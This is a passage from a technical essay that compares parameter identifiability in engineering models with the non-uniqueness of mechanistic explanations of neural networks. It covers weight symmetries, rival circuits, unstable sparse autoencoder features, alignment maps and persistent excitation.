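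**Differential algebra.** Lennart Ljung and Torkel Glad published this approach in 1994 for models made of polynomials, and it extends to ratios of polynomials. The engineer differentiates and substitutes until the hidden states disappear. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) uses a small example with two states that feed each other, where a sensor measures only the first:

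$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = b\,x_2 - a\,x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = c\,x_1 - d\,x_2$$

Solving the first equation for $x_2$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$\frac{d^2x_1}{dt^2} + (a+d)\,\frac{dx_1}{dt} + (ad-bc)\,x_1 = 0$$

The data can therefore determine $a+d$ and $ad-bc$, but none of the four parameters individually. Programs such as DAISY carry out the elimination automatically. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) warns that reading off coefficients in this way can make a parameter look identifiable when it is not. Suppose a state $x$ never changes, and two sensors read $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = \theta x + \theta^2$. The coefficient of $y_1$ in $y_2 = \theta y_1 + \theta^2$ is $\theta$, so $\theta$ looks identifiable. But each sensor records only a constant, and if $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 8$, $\theta$ could be either 2 or −4.

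Elimination takes a lot of computation for large models, though less than it used to. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, no longer consider structural identifiability a bottleneck for models made of ordinary differential equations. They cite a procedure that found two groups of parameters that no data could separate in a model with 21 states and 75 parameters, and rewrote the model within minutes. Choosing new parameters that a biologist can interpret remains difficult. None of these programs could process a language model with billions of weights, so mathematicians study the network's architecture instead.

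### When the data run out

Practical identifiability depends on the data that the engineer actually has. The traditional check uses the Fisher information matrix, which for independent measurement errors of size $\sigma$ is

$$F_{ij} = \sum_t \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial y(t)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial y(t)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

The entries of the Fisher information matrix are large when small changes in the parameters change the output a lot relative to the noise. Inverting the matrix gives approximate variances for the estimates. If two parameters have interchangeable effects, like $k_1$ and $k_2$, the matrix has no inverse.

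The weakness of this method is that it looks only at the immediate neighbourhood of the best fit and assumes that the misfit keeps growing as a parabola. In a nonlinear model, the misfit may rise a little and then level off. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed using the profile likelihood instead:

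$$\chi^2_{PL}(\theta_i) = \min_{\theta_j,\; j\neq i} \chi^2(\theta)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the sum of squared residuals, with each residual divided by the size of its measurement error before squaring. The engineer holds one parameter at a chosen value, refits all the others, records $\chi^2$, and repeats this at other values. The recorded values form the parameter's profile. If the profile is flat, the other parameters can always compensate, and the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. If the profile has a lowest point but stays below the threshold for rejection in one or both directions, the parameter is practically unidentifiable. If the profile crosses the threshold on both sides, the parameter is identifiable, and the crossings mark its confidence interval.

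Raue and colleagues applied this to a model of a cell's signalling pathway with seven unknowns. Four had flat profiles because the measurements were in arbitrary units and contained no absolute concentrations. A fifth, the rate at which a protein complex enters the nucleus, had a lower limit of about 0.07 but no upper limit. The curvature method gave this rate an interval of 0.07 to 1.4, which wrongly suggests that the data rule out fast import. They then simulated two extra measurements, an absolute starting concentration and the fraction of the protein that had formed pairs at 20 minutes. Because the four parameters with flat profiles were tied together, as the profiles had shown, the first measurement made all four structurally identifiable. With both measurements, the import rate also had an upper limit, but one of the four was still practically unidentifiable.

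### Sloppy models

A model can predict well even when almost all of its parameters are poorly constrained. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published biological models, with parameter counts from about ten to more than 200. For each model, they computed the matrix of second derivatives of the misfit with respect to the logarithms of the parameters. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are stiff directions, combinations of parameters that strongly affect the model's behaviour, while those with small eigenvalues are sloppy directions, along which the parameters can change a great deal with little effect. In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, which makes the region of acceptable parameters over a thousand times longer in its sloppiest direction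 than in its stiffest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly, so no natural cutoff separated the important combinations from the others.

One of the models describes how cells respond to growth factors. An earlier fit of its 48 parameters to 68 data points had left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the fitted model still precisely predicted how one protein would behave after a drug blocked part of the pathway. To match that precision by measuring parameters directly, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 relevant ones to within 25%. Leaving one of them uncertain by a factor of 1,000 could ruin the prediction. The original fit didn't need such precise parameter values because it constrained the combinations of parameters that the prediction depends on.

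Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameters. Raue and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that poorly determined parameters make for poorly determined predictions. The injected drug shows how each can be right. The blood curve depends only on $k_1+k_2$, so a forecast of the next dose is safe, but a forecast for kidney failure depends on the split. The only way to know is to check each prediction separately. Wieland and colleagues describe a method that fixes the predicted value $z$ and refits all the parameters $p$:

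$$PPL(z) = \min_{p\,:\,g_{\text{pred}}(p)=z} \chi^2(p)$$

where $g_{\text{pred}}(p)$ is the model's prediction. If widely different values of $z$ fit the data about equally well, the prediction is loose.

Gathering data to pin down the loose parameters can backfire. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that experiments chosen for this purpose can make details the model omits important, so that the model no longer fits. Even a precise prediction can come from a wrong mechanism. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that one pathway in a model, with adjusted parameters, may stand in for two parallel pathways in the real system. This may be acceptable to someone who only needs the forecast, but interpretability researchers usually want the mechanism, so good predictions are not enough for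 them if the parameters remain loose.

### Different weights, same network

Researchers who study a trained network already have its weights, so they do not need to estimate them. But other weights may produce exactly the same function. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that if switching to such weights alters some internal quantity, that quantity is a property of the parameterisation and not of the model. Researchers can instead interpret quantities that are the same in all the equivalent parameterisations.

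The simplest change is to reorder the hidden units. Take a network $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and let $P$ be a matrix that permutes the units. Then

$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

The numbering of units is therefore arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. The scale of a ReLU unit's activation is also arbitrary, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c>0$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes its activation 100 times larger but leaves the network's output the same. Ranking ReLU units by activation size is therefore unreliable, and multiplying each activation by the unit's outgoing weights is better because the scaling factor cancels.

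Mathematicians have proved that, for some networks, simple changes like these are the only ones that leave the function unchanged. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it doesn't change the function. Sussmann proved that if two such networks compute the same function and neither has a redundant unit, they have the same number of units and differ only by reorderings and sign changes. A network with $n$ hidden units therefore has $2^n\,n!$ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. In 1994, Charles Fefferman proved a similar theorem for tanh networks with any number of layers. Barring special coincidences among the weights, the function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each,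 and the weights, except for reorderings and sign changes.

Both theorems require the functions to be exactly equal, and two networks that agree only approximately may have very different weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies ways to change the weights of some ReLU networks, beyond reordering and rescaling units, without changing the function. For example, if two units in a layer are active on every input that reaches them, they behave linearly, so one can mix them in many ways and undo the mixing in the next layer.

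### The freedom inside an attention head

An attention head decides how much one position draws on another by comparing a query with a key. Write the activations at positions $m$ and $n$ as row vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$. The head multiplies them by its matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the score is the dot product of the results:

$$(x_mW_Q)(x_nW_K)^{\top} = x_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}$$

Now replace $W_Q$ with $W_QU^{\top}$ and $W_K$ with $W_KU^{-1}$, where $U$ is any invertible matrix:

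$$(W_QU^{\top})(W_KU^{-1})^{\top} = W_Q\,U^{\top}(U^{\top})^{-1}\,W_K^{\top} = W_QW_K^{\top}$$

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, so each head allows a change of coordinates like the one in linear state-space models. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head moves, allow the same kind of change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones that leave the attention layer's function unchanged. The theorem assumes that each weight matrix has full rank and that no two heads share the same query-key product.

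Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which leaves much less freedom. It splits the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes

$$x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is the combined rotation for the distance between the two positions. The rotation now sits between $U^{\top}$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $U^{\top}$ commutes with the rotations for all distances. The matrices that do so turn and rescale each pair of coordinates separately:

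$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Tran and colleagues prove, again under mild conditions, that the queries and keys have no other freedom. For a head with 128 query coordinates, rotary encoding reduces the count of free numbers from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom.

The remaining freedom in the parameters can still change the cosine similarity between keys without changing any score. For example, a head with two pairs of coordinates might have the keys $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$, whose cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first pair by 3 in every key and dividing it by 3 in every query leaves all the scores the same, but the keys become $(3,0,1,0)$ and $(3,0,-1,0)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosine similarity of their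 keys. Under KeyDiff, two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. The method may still work well in practice, but cosines between keys cannot explain what the head computes.

### Finding quantities to interpret

The table lists changes that do not affect the network's output. The last row applies to networks that use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream using only its overall size.

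| Part of the network | Permitted change | What it alters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | Reorder the units | Each unit's number | The units and their connections |
| ReLU unit | Scale incoming weights up, outgoing weights down | The size of the activation | When the unit is active, and its contribution to the next layer |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible $U$ | Lengths and angles of queries and keys | $W_QW_K^{\top}$ |
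| Queries and keys, rotary | Turn and scale each pair | The same lengths and angles, though less freely | $W_QR_nW_K^{\top}$ for each distance $n$ |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible matrix | The value vectors | The product of the value and output matrices |
| Residual stream | Rotate the whole stream | Individual coordinates | Lengths and angles |

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the lengths and angles in it are facts about that network. But anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the pattern recurs across training runs. Training can favour some versions of the weights over others. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, and for a ReLU unit the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size.

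These symmetries matter when researchers compare trained networks. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small transformers several times from different starting points. When they averaged the weights of two such networks, the resulting network performed worse than the two did on average. Matching up the heads alone left between 41% and 96% of this gap, depending on the task. Also aligning the matrices inside each head reduced it to 7–12%, which means that much of the apparent difference between the networks was a difference in coordinates. When they retrained entire networks on large data sets, alignment did not remove the gap. Those networks may have learned different solutions, or the search may have missed the right alignment.

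Researchers still need evidence that an invariant quantity is related to how the model behaves. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives a number $\rho$, computed only from the weights, that measures how strongly a head can respond to rotary position encoding. In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction-head behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. That is strong enough to suggest which heads to examine first, but a researcher would still have to run the model to find out what a given head does.

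## Whether a neural network has one mechanistic explanation

A researcher who knows every weight and interprets only quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates still has to choose a higher-level explanation of what the network does. Any such explanation leaves out most of the network, and different researchers can leave out different parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how much freedom this allows by training networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and check each one.

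### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation has to state where in the network the computation happens and which logic gates, such as AND and OR, it combines. Some interpretability researchers look for the location first and others start from a candidate algorithm, so the team tried both.

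They first looked for where the computation happens by listing every possible circuit in the network and running each one alone, with everything outside it deleted. They found 85 circuits that got every XOR answer right. Then, working layer by layer, they matched each unit in these circuits with every logic gate that fit its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

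Starting with the algorithm, they took a formula for XOR and searched for units that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping activations between two runs, as in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers. A match was perfect if every swap changed the output as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas and found perfect matches for both. After leaving out redundant matches, they counted 159.

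A second XOR network, from the paper's appendix, helps explain why there are rival interpretations. In one of its circuits, two first-layer units have high activations when neither input is on, middling activations when one is on, and low activations when both are on. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher must split this range in two. Splitting it above the middle level makes the unit a NOR gate (neither input is on), and splitting it below makes the unit a NAND gate (the inputs are not both on). All 24 interpretations of this circuit treat one of these units as a NAND gate and the other as a NOR gate. The first unit is the NAND gate in half of them, and the second unit is in the other half.

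This disagreement is partly an artefact of the model structure. If the explanation could use a variable with three values, for the number of inputs that are on, one description would fit both units and nobody would have to choose. Other rivals hardly disagree at all. Two of the formulas that fit this network are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

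and each is a rewriting of the other by the ordinary rules of logic. The raw counts therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. But some of the ambiguity is real. In the same network, for instance, either of two units could hold the value of $A \vee B$.

Larger networks had far more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four made no significant difference. The researchers had expected some reduction, because a network trained on more tasks might use a smaller part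 of itself for each one. Language models perform many tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they are also far larger.

The researchers warn that the problem may not occur in language models, which differ drastically from small networks trained on logic gates, but they say anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why. Their counts for different sizes are lower bounds, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports alternative groups of neurons in pretrained language models, more often when the model is unsure of its answer.

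### Many circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in five pretrained Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, a task that induction heads perform. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. An automated method went through the connections between components and deleted each one whose removal changed the output by less than a set threshold. Three runs per model and condition, each on fresh words, gave 75 circuits.

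The circuits differed between bands, but the differences were weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, but two runs on the same band had only 39% in common. The circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. However, the connections that the method had selected for just one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own.

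In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. This shared core contains most of the heads that do the copying. The connections found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of that performance, with the lowest recovery in the largest model.

A method that never finds a difference would also have produced this result, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when it opened with one cue, and to recall the answer from a memorised table when it opened with another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The original procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules shared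 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control is fairly easy because the two rules use such different parts, so the procedure might still have missed a subtler difference between rare and common words.

Earlier studies could have missed the problem because many of them test a circuit leniently. If a component has even one connection in the circuit, they keep all its outgoing connections, including those that the method deleted. In these experiments, lenient testing raised the accuracy of the strict core by between 22 and 85 percentage points. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%, so a badly incomplete circuit looked almost perfect.

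The evidence covers one family of models and two tasks, the second of which was a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. It also covers only connections between whole components, so specialisation could still exist at particular word positions or among features inside a component. Circuits did slightly better, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, on the band they were extracted from. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced deleted activations with zero, but that change also brought the larger models so close to total failure that no difference could be detected.

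### Rival circuits as an equivalence class

Makou and colleagues suggest that a discovery method draws samples from an equivalence class of circuits. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of measurements that the researcher has chosen, the class of a circuit $C$ is

$$E(C) = \{C' : m(C') = m(C)\ \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}\}$$

We can treat the 85 XOR circuits as one class, which has the same form as the set $I(\theta)$ of parameter settings that produce identical outputs. The class is then the result, and each circuit is an arbitrary representative of it, like one choice of internal coordinates for a linear model. If we instead treat the circuits as competing answers, at most one can be right, and we have no way to find it.

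Which algorithms belong to the class depends on the tests. In the earlier example, we ran a network that adds three numbers, first on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6. If an activation holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from the second run to the first should give 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, the same copy should give 1 + 11 = 12, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two algorithms. If the second run uses 4, 5, 9 instead, the predictions are 12 and 15, and the result excludes one algorithm from the class.

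Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found circuits that do not form such a class. The circuits were meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Mahale combined published options for the search method, the type of ablation, the score and several other settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common account, from 41% of the circuits, located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, located it in late layers. The circuits were also not interchangeable, because their agreement on which sentences they got right was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

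The studies conflict partly because they included different circuits. Makou and colleagues used one method, and in all but the smallest model their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale included circuits ranging from 10 to 10,000 connections, and those of the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time, which makes them poor explanations. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, pairs still pointed to different layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

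Even at the sizes where circuits were right about 95% of the time, kappa stayed below 0.05, and the copying circuits may also agree little more than chance predicts. In the models above 70 million parameters, two copying circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The copying circuits are therefore equivalent in average accuracy but may fail on different prompts. A researcher who cares about individual prompts should include correctness on each prompt in $\mathcal{M}$ and expect a smaller class.

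Finding several circuits in a class does not imply that the network has several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues think their results show that circuit extraction is noisy and that different sets of connections can perform the same function. They leave open whether the models contain independent pathways, each sufficient on its own. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers use different examples of the same concept.

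### Feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders learn different features even when the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on identical data in identical order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. For autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

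Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. So a feature's clear meaning is not evidence that another run would find it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier work used smaller dictionaries and a different design, and both increased the overlap in their own tests.

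*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Patrick Leask and colleagues that the features of sparse autoencoders are not canonical units, because they vary with the size of the dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their rarer use.

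The unstable features may be different axes for the same part of the activation space. If some of a network's true features lie in one plane, different training runs can find different sets of directions that span it. In a simulation with 20 such features and 80 in general positions, Gerasimov and colleagues recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This freedom is the same as the freedom to choose $T$ in a linear state-space model, except that it applies to only part of the space.

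In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run span roughly the same subspace as those of another. But that subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable features. Knowing the subspace therefore narrows down the possible features only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues also do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

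More training lowered the unstable share only to about 8%. An older design, which penalises the sum of the activations, brought it below 1% at similar sparsity, but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A stronger prior can make every run give the same answer even if that answer is wrong. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

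### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The algorithm-first strategy has a more basic problem. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, defines whether a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen alignment between the two. In that method the alignment is a rotation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the researcher may use any invertible function $\phi$ instead. The swap then becomes

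$$h_b \;\mapsto\; \phi^{-1}\big[(I-\Pi)\,\phi(h_b) + \Pi\,\phi(h_s)\big]$$

with $h_b$, $h_s$ and $\Pi$ as before. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some $\phi$ aligns any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough $\phi$ can then turn each activation into whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for. The adding network would match "first two numbers first" and "last two numbers first" equally well on every pair of runs, because $\phi$ would be doing the addition.

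Their experiments support this. Using flexible maps on untrained, randomly initialised language models, they predicted the effects of swaps with 100% accuracy on a task like Mahale's. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly, which is not true of some features. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. However, they found that networks needed simpler maps as training went on, so the map's complexity is worth reporting.

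An untrained network is a useful control here. If the same kind of map aligns the algorithm with random weights just as well, the alignment is no evidence about what the trained network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same check on dictionaries. Features from a GPT-2 with random weights still received automatic explanations with high scores, but few of those features reappeared across seeds.

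### Properties that are unique

Some internal properties do follow from a language model's behaviour. At the last step, a typical model turns the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and compares it with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$:

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Dividing by the probability of a reference token $y_0$ and taking logarithms removes the sum:

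$$\log\frac{p(y\,|\,x)}{p(y_0\,|\,x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Now suppose that a second model, with functions $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ and vectors of the same length $d$, gives the same probabilities in every context. Choose $d$ tokens for which the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent in both models, and make them the columns of matrices $L$ and $\tilde L$. Then

$$L^{\top} f(x) = \tilde L^{\top} \tilde f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde f(x) = \big(\tilde L^{\top}\big)^{-1} L^{\top} f(x) = A\,f(x)$$

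with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every context. The representations are unique up to a linear map. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved results of this kind, and *All or None* (2024) extends them to models whose vectors have different lengths.

Therefore, if a linear probe can read some property from $f(x)$, another linear probe can read it from $\tilde f(x)$. Angles and single coordinates may differ between the two. The result also partly justifies the restriction to linear maps at this layer, because models with the same behaviour differ there only by a linear map. But it assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have, and it concerns only the final representation. Two models could compute the same $f(x)$ by different algorithms.

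Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation without finding it. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test uses variants of each network, made by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its original or those of the other network, allowing for linear changes of coordinates. If the two networks share an explanation, the two outcomes should be equally common, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if one outcome always occurs.

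One test with known answers used hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in one family also share their design and training data, which may account for some of the similarity. The method also requires a known circuit to determine which components can safely be altered.

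### Whether uniqueness matters

The case for demanding a unique explanation is that rival mechanisms that agree on every test so far may disagree about a change nobody has tried, just as the two patients' blood curves match until their kidneys fail. Paulo and Belrose cite researchers who hope to list all of a model's features and so check that it will never lie. That check needs the right list, so it cannot rely on one that changes with the random seed. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each omission. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

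Others reply that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics without having to choose between them, because the two give the same predictions even though they posit different basic quantities. In interpretability, critics of distributed alignment search objected that its interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered that the resulting explanations still predict and control what the model does. Both sides can be right, because they want different things from an explanation. The pragmatic position has a weakness, because an explanation that succeeds in the conditions someone has tested may fail in others.

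A third option is to report what all members of the class share, as an engineer reports $k_1+k_2$ when the data cannot separate the two rates. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. A majority vote works better than a strict intersection when a network has backup routes. If either of two connections will do and each circuit contains only one, the intersection contains neither, and the circuit built from it fails. That may be why the strict core did so badly in the largest model. The accurate report would be "one or the other", which a single diagram cannot express. When the candidates contradict one another, as Mahale's do about early and late layers, there may be little to report except that they disagree.

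The table sets out what a researcher could still claim under each view.

| Result | Only a unique account counts | Prediction and control suffice | Report what is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 85 XOR circuits | Not an explanation | Gives every XOR answer correctly | Whatever all 85 have in common |
| One copying circuit in a Pythia model | The list of connections fails | Good for average accuracy, unproven for single prompts | The majority core, with its copying heads |
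| A feature from one dictionary | Fails if other seeds do not reproduce it, and may fail even if they do | Acceptable if it detects or steers something reliably | The feature if it recurs, otherwise the subspace it lies in |
| An algorithm aligned by an unrestricted map | Fails | Fails, because the map can do the work | Nothing, because every algorithm fits |
| A property that a linear probe reads from the final representation | Holds for all models with the same outputs | Holds, and supports detection | Holds |

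## Choosing inputs that reveal the system

Two explanations can fit the data equally well only because they agree on every input tried so far. The two algorithms for adding three numbers agreed until a 9 replaced the 6 in one run. Engineers have a precise theory of which inputs fail to distinguish between explanations.

The simplest case is a system $y = \varphi\theta$, where $\varphi$ is known and $\theta$ is not. One noise-free measurement gives $\theta$ if and only if $\varphi$ is not zero. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so when $\varphi$ is zero, the formula $y/\varphi$ gives an estimate of 0 whatever $\theta$ is. Ordinary identification software can similarly return one of many possible answers without a warning.

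### Persistent excitation

Suppose the output depends on the last two inputs:

$$y(t) = b_1\,u(t-1) + b_2\,u(t-2)$$

If the engineer holds the input at a constant $c$, the output is $(b_1+b_2)\,c$. The record determines only the sum $b_1+b_2$, so $b_1=3$, $b_2=1$ fits as well as $b_1=0$, $b_2=4$.

To find out in advance whether an input has this defect, let $R_u(\tau)$ be the long-run average of $u(t)\,u(t-\tau)$ and arrange these averages in a matrix:

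$$R_n = \begin{pmatrix} R_u(0) & \cdots & R_u(n-1) \\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ R_u(n-1) & \cdots & R_u(0) \end{pmatrix}$$

An input is persistently exciting of order $n$ if $R_n$ is positive definite, which means that $m^{\top}R_n\,m > 0$ for every nonzero list of weights $m$. The proof in KTH's *Fundamental Properties*, a set of lecture notes from Stockholm, rests on the fact that this product is the average of

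$$\big(m_1u(t-1) + \dots + m_nu(t-n)\big)^2$$

The condition therefore fails when there is a fixed, nonzero vector of weights $m$ for which the weighted sum of any $n$ successive inputs is zero. An engineer could then add $m$ to the true coefficients without changing the output. For the constant input, $m = (1,-1)$ is such a vector.

| Input | Order | Combination that is always zero |
|---|---|---|
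| Constant | 1 | $u(t-1) - u(t-2)$ |
| One sinusoid of frequency $\omega$ | 2 | $u(t-1) - 2\cos(\omega)\,u(t-2) + u(t-3)$ |
| Sum of $F$ different sinusoids | $2F$ | One with $2F+1$ terms |
| White noise | Every order | None |

For a sinusoid of amplitude one, the determinant of $R_2$ is $\tfrac14\sin^2\omega$, which is positive at any frequency between zero and half the sampling rate. A single sinusoid can therefore determine $b_1$ and $b_2$, but not a third coefficient. White noise has no correlation between one moment and the next, so its $R_n$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

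### Willems' fundamental lemma

Most systems also have hidden states. In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues published what is now known as the fundamental lemma, which covers such systems if they are linear and controllable. Controllable means that some input can drive the state from any value to any other. If the input in one recorded run is exciting enough, every possible stretch of inputs and outputs of a given length is a weighted sum of stretches of that length from the recording.

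In symbols, let the record have $T$ steps and put all its windows of length $L$ side by side in a Hankel matrix:

$$H_L(u) = \begin{pmatrix} u(0) & u(1) & \cdots & u(T-L) \\ u(1) & u(2) & \cdots & u(T-L+1) \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ u(L-1) & u(L) & \cdots & u(T-1) \end{pmatrix}$$

For a finite record, persistent excitation of order $L$ means that the rows of $H_L(u)$ are linearly independent. If the system has $n$ states and the input is persistently exciting of order $n+L$, then

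$$\{\text{all input-output trajectories of length } L\} = \operatorname{im}\begin{pmatrix} H_L(u) \\ H_L(y) \end{pmatrix}$$

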